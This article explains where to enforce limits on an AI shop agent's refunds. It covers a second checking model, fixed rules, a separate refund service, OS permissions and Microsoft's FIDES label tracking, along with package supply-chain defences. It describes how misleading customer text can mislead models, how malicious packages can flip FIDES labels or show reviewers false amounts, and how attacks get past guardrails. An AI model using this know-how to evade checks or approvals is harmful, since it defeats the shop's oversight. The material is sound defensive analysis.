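Suppose the shop allows refunds only within 30 days, up to the price paid, and to the original card, and requires human approval for refunds above $100. It could enforce these limits in several places.

A second language model inside the process could check from the conversation whether the refund follows the rule. It may catch an implausible story that a fixed rule would accept, but the text that misled the first model may also mislead the second, especially if both come from the same provider.

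A fixed rule inside the process compares the date and amount with the order, and the wording of a message cannot change the result. However, the rule has to read the price from the order database. If the agent's model supplies both the price and the refund amount, the rule only checks that the model's two figures agree. The rule also cannot verify that the headphones were broken, so a dishonest customer can still get a refund within the limits.

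The shop could instead run the rule as a separate service on another machine and keep the payment key there. The agent sends an order number and an amount, and the service looks up the order and applies the rule. A malicious package in the agent's process can no longer read the payment key or change the rule. It can still request any refund that the rule permits, because its requests are indistinguishable from the agent's. If 400 recent orders averaging $50 qualify, the package could trigger $20,000 in refunds. The money would go to the original customers, so the attacker might gain nothing, but the shop would still lose it. A daily limit of $2,000 on automatic refunds would hold the loss to that amount per day.

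Operating-system permissions work at a lower level. The shop could run the agent under an account that cannot read the payment key, edit the rule or connect to the payment service. The operating system enforces these limits whatever the Python code does, unless the operating system itself has a flaw. LangChain's *Security policy* recommends similar measures, including narrow permissions, read-only credentials and containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine. But permissions apply to files and connections and cannot distinguish a $20 refund from a $2,000 one, so the shop still needs a rule that checks the amount.

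| Place of the check | Misleading input | Altered code in the agent's process | Changes by the agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model, in-process | may fail | fails | fails if the agent can edit its settings |
| Fixed rule, in-process | holds if the order data are reliable | fails | fails if the agent can edit the rule |
| Separate refund service | holds if the order data are reliable | limits hold, but permitted refunds go through | holds if the agent cannot change the service |
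| Operating-system permissions | hold, but cannot judge a refund | hold for files, keys and connections denied to the process | hold if the agent cannot change its permissions |

The last column depends on what the agent can access. Write-protecting the rule does not help if the agent can publish a new version of the application, or if it holds a token that controls the whole code repository, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

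Human approval has a similar weakness when it happens inside the framework. The reviewer's screen shows what the agent's process sends it, so altered code could display a refund of $20 while requesting one of $2,000. The separate service can prevent this by showing the reviewer the amount it is about to pay.

A separate service is also less independent of the agent if the two share packages. Suppose that in a given year a malicious release has a 3% chance of reaching the agent and a 2% chance of reaching the service. If these events are independent, the chance of both is 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.06%. If one percentage point of each risk comes from a library that both programs use, the chance of both rises to about 1%, or 17 times as high. The shop can reduce this overlap by writing the service with very few packages, which is feasible because the service needs neither an agent loop nor a language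 model. Using fewer packages also makes the service easier to verify.

### FIDES and information-flow control

Microsoft's Agent Framework includes a more ambitious defence against misleading input, called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). It tracks where the information in an agent's conversation came from and uses this to decide which tools may run. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced FIDES in May as an optional, experimental feature of the Python version.

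Each piece of content has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" for information that the developer controls and "untrusted" for text that an outsider could have written. The confidentiality label has three levels, from "public" through "private" to "user identity", which covers personal data and credentials. When an agent combines several pieces of content, the result takes the more restrictive value of each label:

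integrity = untrusted if any piece is untrusted, otherwise trusted

confidentiality = the highest level of any piece

Developers specify whether each tool accepts untrusted content and the highest confidentiality level it may handle. Before a tool runs, FIDES compares these settings with the labels of everything the model has read during the run. If the labels violate either setting, FIDES blocks the call or asks a person to approve it. The decision does not depend on the model detecting an attack.

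Suppose that the shop's refund tool does not accept untrusted content, and that another tool, which replies to public reviews, may use only public information:

| Step | Labels of the new content | Labels of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's email | untrusted, private | untrusted, private |
| Look up the order | trusted, user identity | untrusted, user identity |
| Request a refund | none | FIDES blocks the call because the conversation is untrusted |
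| Reply to a public review | none | FIDES blocks the call because the conversation contains personal data |

The same mechanism can therefore prevent both an unwanted action and a leak. In its default mode, FIDES also hides untrusted tool results from the main model, which receives only a reference to the text and so cannot follow instructions in it. A second model without tools can read and summarise the text, and FIDES labels the summary as untrusted too. However, the main model then has to work from summaries, and each summary requires another model call.

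### Errors in labelling and the cost of strict rules

The protection depends on accurate labels. In its May announcement, Microsoft said that a tool without a label counts as trusted, and asked users whether a stricter default would be better. Its current FIDES documentation lists "untrusted" as the default for the output of such tools. If Microsoft changed the default between the two, developers who forgot a label had much weaker protection before the change. A later release could also set the default to "trusted" for every agent that relies on it.

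Other unlabelled content still counts as trusted and public. This is reasonable for the developer's own instructions, but the shop's customers write directly to the agent. If the shop doesn't label their messages, FIDES treats them like the developer's instructions. That may be acceptable at a company where only employees use the agent, but the shop should label every customer message as untrusted.

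Once untrusted text enters a conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that text, and Microsoft acknowledges that this can be too cautious. Almost every refund begins with a customer's complaint, which is untrusted text. Suppose the shop's agent handles 150 refunds a day. If the refund tool does not accept untrusted content, staff have to approve all 150, which takes five hours at two minutes each. If the shop relied instead on its fixed rule that only refunds over $100 need approval, and 30 refunds exceeded that amount, approvals would take one hour.

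The other 850 conversations may not be affected. The agent can answer a question about delivery times even if the conversation is untrusted, because answering doesn't require a restricted tool. FIDES therefore interferes most with tasks where an outsider's text has to lead to a sensitive action, which include most of the shop's refunds but few of its enquiries.

Costa and colleagues, who developed the method in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, examined this tradeoff more generally. They used a formal model to work out which security properties label tracking can enforce, and a classification of tasks to compare the security and usefulness of different agent designs. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, provided that the labels and the code are correct. Measuring how much useful work the rules prevent requires tests on realistic tasks.

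Developers can measure how often the rules would block legitimate calls by their own agents. FIDES has a trial mode that tracks labels but blocks nothing, and Microsoft suggests using its log to see which calls the rules would have stopped. The shop could count the legitimate refunds among those calls before turning enforcement on. If it forgets to turn enforcement on, its agent is no safer than one without FIDES.

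### Rules do not protect the library that enforces them

Microsoft calls FIDES deterministic because the same labels and settings always lead to the same decision. This is an advantage over a check that depends on a model's judgement, but it holds only if the code applying the rules is intact. FIDES runs in the agent's process, where its labels and settings are ordinary data. Another package could therefore change a label from "untrusted" to "trusted" or turn off enforcement by changing a single setting.

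The malicious releases of Microsoft Agent Framework in November show that an attacker can get around a guardrail without tampering with it. The releases stole credentials without using any of the agent's tools, so FIDES, which checks tool calls, could not have blocked the theft even when unaltered and correctly configured.

FIDES limits what the model can make the process do, but only a boundary outside the process can limit what the process's own code does. The shop could use FIDES to stop a customer's email from triggering a refund, and a separate service to keep the payment key away from the agent's packages.

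Research on agent security has concentrated on misleading input. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% concerned the information agents take in, including prompt injection, while only four (4.7%) concerned actions, such as misuse of tools or escapes from isolated environments.

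Hossain and colleagues consider prompt injection's share of the papers out of proportion to the real risks, but a count of papers cannot establish how common or harmful each type of attack is. Their search terms included "prompt injection", which probably increased its share, and the search may have missed general research on package security that doesn't mention agents. Still, a guardrail that performs well in most of these papers has passed a test against misleading text, which is little evidence that it would resist altered code.

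### The case for guardrails in the framework

Checks inside a framework have access to the whole conversation, an advantage that would be hard to replicate outside it. Suppose a customer asks only when a parcel will arrive, and the agent responds by requesting a $60 refund. The separate refund service would allow it because the order qualifies, and the operating system would register only a permitted connection. A check around the tool call can compare the refund with the customer's question and detect that the customer didn't ask for one.

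FIDES also needs this access because it has to follow each piece of text through every tool and model call to keep its labels accurate. An outside service could do the same only by relying on the framework for that information, and a package that had altered the framework could falsify it.

One release can fix a mistake in a shared guardrail for every team that installs the update. Many small teams would probably write no guardrail at all if a framework did not offer one.

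The disadvantage is that all users of a framework have the same gaps in protection. OpenAI's tool checks don't cover certain built-in tools, so every application that relies only on these checks leaves those tools unchecked. LangChain's personal-data check skips tool results in every agent that keeps its default settings.

The earlier comparison between one framework and ten also applies to guardrails. Suppose 1,000 companies could either share a check that misses 3% of new attacks or each write their own, which would miss 10%. An attack aimed at all of them would succeed against an average of 30 companies with the shared check and 100 with separate ones. The shared check protects each company better, but 3% of attacks would get past it at all 1,000 companies at once. If the separate checks failed independently, an attack would almost never succeed against more than 150 companies.

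In practice, checks that teams write themselves would not be fully independent. Many teams would use one of the same few language models to judge requests, or a coding model to write the rules. Their mistakes would then overlap, so writing their own checks would remove less of the shared risk than in the example.

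## Measures against shared failure and the evidence for them

A separate refund service limits what a malicious package can do once it runs inside the agent's process. Other measures make it less likely to get that far, or help the shop repair or replace a faulty package. Few of them work against all three kinds of failure:

| Measure | Malicious release | Shared flaw | Breaking change | Main evidence |
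|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact versions with hashes | keeps it out until the next update | keeps the flaw in place | keeps it out until the next update | simulation, incidents |
| Waiting before installing | works if someone finds it in time | delays the fix | works if someone reports it in time | replay of past attacks |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | stop some stolen credentials | no effect | no effect | replay of past attacks |
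| Signed records of origin | can reveal an unusual release | no effect | no effect | replay, live test of the cost |
| Component inventory | speeds up the clean-up | speeds up patching | little effect | expert advice |
| Narrow credentials | limit the damage | limit the damage | no effect | incidents |
| Fewer dependencies | fewer ways in | fewer flaws | fewer conflicts | mostly reasoning |
| Tested fallback | restores service, not stolen keys | allows a shutdown of the flawed package | restores service | mostly reasoning |

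The studies below either check whether a measure would have stopped known attacks or simulate its effects. None compares break-ins at organisations that use a measure with break-ins at similar ones that don't, which would be the best test.

### Exact versions and file hashes

Recording a hash fixes the contents of a release, which pinning its version number does not. This difference mattered on PyPI because, until 2026, someone with publishing rights could add a new file to an old release. Willison quotes PyPI's Seth Larson, who wrote in July that the registry now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. Larson knew of no attack that had used this gap. Hashes also protect against files added during the first 14 days, when PyPI still accepts them. PyPI advises application developers to use a lock file, which records the version and hash of every package they install, including transitive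 dependencies.

Pinning only the direct dependencies is much less useful. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of installations for a large sample of npm packages and GitHub projects, with and without such pins, assuming that developers made no manual updates. With pins, the average project had 8.8 outdated dependencies instead of 6.0, and its exposure to known vulnerabilities rose by about a quarter. The average number of dependencies that could change on their own fell only from 432 to 428.

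In projects with 498 or more dependencies, pinning the direct dependencies even increased that number. When two packages require different versions of a third, npm installs both, and each version can bring in further packages. Python normally allows only one version of each package, so pinning there should not have this effect, but it causes more conflicts.

An application's lock file fixes the versions of its transitive dependencies as well as its direct ones, so the word "futile" in the title does not apply to it. A package cannot pass its lock file on to its users, but the shop's agent is an application and can have its own. However, someone has to update the file, because any flaw in the locked versions stays until they do.

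### Waiting before installing new releases

A waiting period, often called a dependency cooldown, makes an installer ignore releases younger than a chosen age. According to Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the main Python installers (pip, uv and Poetry) and npm now offer cooldowns.

The most detailed evidence comes from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. Half of the 41 malicious releases were online for no more than 3.1 hours. Waiting one day before installing a new release would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. Those 40 were all removed within 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have kept out just as many. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

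All of these attacks were discovered, and all involved stolen credentials. A one-day wait would also have kept out the malicious releases of LiteLLM in October and Microsoft Agent Framework in November, but a seven-day wait would not have stopped event-stream or xz, which went undetected for 46 and 33 days. In William Woodruff's earlier review of ten attacks, including xz, eight lasted less than a week. His estimate that waiting reduces exposure by 80–90% is therefore reasonable for well-known attacks, but undiscovered attacks may last longer.

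Few projects delayed their dependency updates when they had to turn the delay on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had tried its waiting period, and most of those chose seven days. In July, GitHub made a three-day wait the default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The default delays only Dependabot's proposals, not packages that developers install by hand.

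### A seven-day wait, hour by hour

Suppose the shop runs version 2.0 of a package, which has an undiscovered flaw. An attacker publishes a malicious version 2.1 on 1 June, and ten days later the maintainers release version 2.2, which fixes the original flaw. Attacks on that flaw begin 20 hours after the advisory, as they did with Langflow.

| Time | Event | Seven-day wait | Seven-day wait, except for security fixes |
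|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 10:00 | attacker publishes 2.1 | shop stays on 2.0 | shop stays on 2.0 |
| 1 June, 13:00 | registry removes 2.1 | unaffected | unaffected |
| 11 June, 09:00 | maintainers publish the advisory and 2.2 | 2.2 is too new to install | update tool proposes 2.2 |
| 12 June, 05:00 | first attacks on the flaw | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| 12 June, 09:00 | shop finishes testing 2.2 | vulnerable | repaired |
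| 18 June, 09:00 | 2.2 is seven days old | repaired | already repaired |

The wait protects the shop from version 2.1 but then leaves it open to attack for 148 hours. The exception cuts this to four hours.

Dependabot makes this exception by default, and PyPI recommends combining a wait with a vulnerability scanner. But the exception depends on good vulnerability records. If maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, the fix waits like any other release. A tool that relied on PyPA's database would have flagged the LangChain flaw six months late. For Langflow, the exception would have moved users quickly to version 1.8.2, which the databases wrongly listed as safe.

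It also gives attackers a reason to disguise a malicious release as a security fix. They would have to get a false advisory into the database the update tool uses, which is harder than publishing a release but also draws attention to that release.

### What if everyone waits?

Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait depend on others to install a new release first and get hacked. If everyone waited a week, the attack might go unnoticed for a week longer. According to Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026), Woodruff answers that security companies look for malicious releases as soon as they appear, because finding them first earns the companies money.

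The LiteLLM attack in March supports both sides. Scanners detected it within minutes, without relying on victims, but PyPI did not quarantine the package until after users had complained. PyPI has since described a system that can automatically quarantine packages reported by trusted researchers. If this works quickly, having everyone wait before installing new releases would do little harm to detection. However, telnyx, the system's first published example, took even longer to quarantine than LiteLLM, though a one-day wait would still have been long enough.

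Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds each release for a few days before anyone can install it normally. During the wait, scanners could examine the release, and the registry would notify the real maintainers that it was coming. This would also protect people who never set up a waiting period, or who bypass theirs by accident. The FutureSearch engineer's laptop is an example of the second problem, because a tool outside the project installed LiteLLM. PyPI therefore recommends setting the wait for the whole computer.

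Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but thinks developers would be reluctant to give up instant publication. A queue would also need an exception for security fixes, and the registry would have to decide which releases qualified.

### Short-lived credentials for publishing

An attacker who steals a publishing token that is valid for years can use it months later. Trusted publishing replaces such tokens with short-lived permissions. The maintainer first tells the registry which code repository and automated workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the service hosting it issues a signed statement of the workflow's identity. The registry compares the statement with the registered details and, if they match, lets the workflow publish. According to GitHub, npm, PyPI and several other registries support trusted publishing.

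The method prevents some attacks only if the project also refuses uploads with ordinary tokens, a setting npm offers. In Santos-Grueiro's replay, this setting would have stopped the 20 of 41 malicious releases that were published with a stolen token alone. It would not have stopped the other 21, because the attackers had taken over a maintainer's whole account and could have changed the setting.

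In June 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, began blocking influential npm accounts from publishing for 72 hours after their email address changes, so that the real owner has time to react to a takeover. This rule might have stopped the March attack on axios, a very popular JavaScript package, because the attacker had changed the email address of the account they took over. Since May, npm has also let maintainers hold each release until someone approves it with a second login factor.

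LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March attack, but this measure did not prevent the October attack. By then the attacker controlled the repository and could use the project's own release process.

### Why a valid signature does not prove that code is harmless

Trusted publishing can also produce a signed record of a release's origin, known as provenance. It identifies the repository and workflow that built the package, so users can notice a release that did not come from the project's usual workflow. It does not show that the code is safe or that the maintainers meant to publish it.

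In June 2026, an attacker used a compromised maintainer account to add a false release workflow to a Red Hat project. The workflow published more than 30 npm packages containing credential-stealing malware. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that all of them had valid provenance because their records correctly named the source repository. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another such package in September. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

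A flaw made public in October affected the registration step. Npm identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. If a project abandoned that name on GitHub, a stranger could claim it and publish the package without stealing any credentials. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that this was possible for more than 1,500 packages.

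GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after the security company Bloom Security reported the problem, according to *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026). Under the new rules, a registration that nobody has validated expires after 48 hours (*GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, The Hacker News, 2026).

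Adebayo reports that the affected packages had over 10 million downloads in total. That averages only about 7,000 each, which LiteLLM reaches in roughly four minutes, so most of the packages were probably obscure. The number of packages at risk also does not show how many of them attackers took over.

### A test of automatic origin checks

Pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has an optional rule to guard against malicious releases. It refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most popular npm packages with the rule on, and it blocked 16 of them. In 14 cases, the cause was the same security fix for the package semver, which a maintainer had published by hand without provenance.

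In the replay, the rule caught only 17 of the 41 malicious releases, and attackers could have evaded it in 15 of those cases by adding evidence of their own. It would have missed the March releases of LiteLLM because earlier versions had no signed records for comparison. After LiteLLM began signing its releases, the rule would have wrongly flagged 56 harmless releases that lacked a signature. Waiting one day before installing new releases would have kept out 36 malicious ones, regardless of their signatures.

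### Component inventories

An inventory, or software bill of materials, lists the packages and versions in a program. When a flaw becomes public, an organisation can use the inventory to find the affected programs quickly, though it doesn't block attacks. If a company has 200 agents and checking each by hand takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes 50 hours of work, whereas searching an up-to-date inventory takes minutes. Attacks on Langflow began 20 hours after a flaw in it became public, so a manual check of that size could finish too late.

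Microsoft's search for flawed versions of langchain-core works this way, but the company sells the tool and gives no figures for the time saved. An inventory also helps only with the software it lists. One that listed the packages in LiteLLM but not the tools used to build it would have missed Trivy, where the March attack began.

Ordinary inventories also omit what an agent is allowed to do. If a flaw lets an attacker control an agent's model, the shop needs to know which agents can issue refunds as well as which ones use LangChain. Wang and colleagues designed AGENTFLOW, a program that maps agents, partly to produce inventories that include each agent's tools, memory and approval rules. Across 5,399 agent programs, it found 238 risky routes from a prompt to a powerful tool. AGENTFLOW can't inspect a finished product whose source code is secret.

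### Narrow credentials

Every credential should permit only what its holder needs. The October attack on LiteLLM shows the risk of granting more, because the experimental agents' token allowed far more than they needed. This is a single incident, but the mechanism is simple enough that the lesson probably applies generally.

For the shop, a narrow model key would have a spending limit and expire soon after it is issued. If a thief can spend at most $50 a day and the shop notices after three days, the loss is at most $150. A key that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who first tries it that evening. But malicious code that is still running can steal the next key too, so expiry helps most when the code runs briefly, for example during an automated rebuild.

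Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* promotes the company's own replacement for LiteLLM, but a replacement that does the same job would hold the same provider keys. The article also recommends installing from a private copy of the registry that contains only approved versions. This would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks unless someone had approved the malicious release, and it keeps packages available during a quarantine. A company that uses a private copy has to pay someone to approve updates.

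### Fewer dependencies and a tested fallback

Removing a package eliminates the risks from its flaws, its maintainers' accounts and its future releases. If each of the 33 known packages in the shop's agent had a 0.1% chance per year of a malicious release, the chance of at least one would be 3.2%, compared with 1% for ten packages. The benefit is smaller if the shop copies a package's code into its own program, because the copy keeps the flaws and no longer receives fixes. Removal works best for packages the agent hardly uses.

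A fallback accepts that the framework may fail and keeps a second way to run the agent. This can be another framework or a short program that calls the model directly. Most of the agents in the interviews by Pan and colleagues followed a fixed sequence of tasks, so a simple program could probably take over much of their work. How much protection it gives depends on the packages it shares with the original:

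| Fallback for an agent on LangChain and LiteLLM | LangChain fails | LiteLLM fails | Pydantic fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, still using LiteLLM | works | fails | fails |
| LangChain, connected directly to one provider | fails | works | fails |
| Own loop, with plain web requests and Python's standard library | works | works | works |

The first two options both depend on pydantic, so a fault in it could affect both. The shop can check for such overlaps by comparing the two lock files. An overlap matters less if the fallback is already installed with an older version of the shared package, since a new malicious release or breaking change will not affect it, but both versions may still contain an old flaw.

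A fallback is most useful after a breaking change or when a flaw has no fix, as happened to Langflow's users in March and April. If credentials are stolen, a fallback can restore service only after the shop replaces the keys. The shop also has to build the fallback beforehand. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, coding models failed in most attempts to build a working agent from memory or source code alone, so a shop can't rely on them to write one that way during an outage.

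To test the fallback, the shop has to use it regularly. If it sends one in 50 of its 1,000 daily conversations to the fallback, it gets 20 real tests a day. The shop should also check that refund approval still works there, because an approval rule that exists only in LangChain's middleware disappears when the shop switches away from LangChain. Keeping the rule in the separate refund service avoids this. Diversity requires this extra work. None of the surveys measured how many teams have a fallback or how often it worked.

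### Who pays for maintenance and review

The companies behind the main frameworks pay for most of their development: LangChain for LangChain and LangGraph, BerriAI for LiteLLM, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Google for their own frameworks. They do not appear to publish how much they spend on security review. Users of the free packages benefit from that spending but have little say in it.

Outside funders pay for some of the security work on shared infrastructure. Alpha-Omega, a project that finances open-source security, funds the positions of the two PyPI security specialists who wrote the registry's report on the March attack. Paterson mentions that Anthropic donated $1.5 million, partly for supply-chain security, to the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. Even so, ReversingLabs reports that eight organisations, including the foundation and Alpha-Omega, have warned that the situation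 is reaching a breaking point and that major users need to commit support. These organisations would receive some of the money, but they also know the workload best.

The second simulation by He and colleagues suggests where such money might be most effective. They assumed that the maintainers of selected npm packages would pin their direct dependencies, review every update at once and catch every malicious one. With 100 well-chosen packages, the average share of npm downloads that an attack reached fell by 30%. If packages could also pass their pinned transitive dependencies on to users, which npm does not allow, that share would fall by 76%. These are upper estimates, because real reviewers would miss some attacks and take time over each update. But they suggest that a small paid team could protect many people who don't review updates themselves.

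### Duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, makes some of this work compulsory for manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | the Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
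| 11 December 2027 | most other duties, including those of open-source stewards |

Manufacturers' main duty now is reporting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This could help other users of the same framework, provided the authorities pass the warning on quickly.

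From December 2027, manufacturers must also check the components they build into their products, including open-source ones, and repair vulnerabilities throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. They must report any flaw they find in a component to its maintainer. Where technically feasible, they must deliver security updates separately from new features, which would make it easier to exempt fixes from a waiting period.

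The Act also requires an inventory, but it has to cover only the top-level dependencies. For the shop's agent, these would be langchain and langchain-litellm. An inventory of only those two would leave out litellm, the package that attackers compromised twice in 2026.

An open-source steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Some foundations probably qualify. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that they take part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities, but they do not face the Act's fines. A company that publishes a free framework may count as a manufacturer if it supplies the framework as part of a business, and that depends on how the company makes its money.

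The shop is not a manufacturer if it only runs the agent for its own customers. The Act also does not place these duties on a volunteer who maintains a small package without making money from it. A manufacturer that builds that package into a product has to check it.
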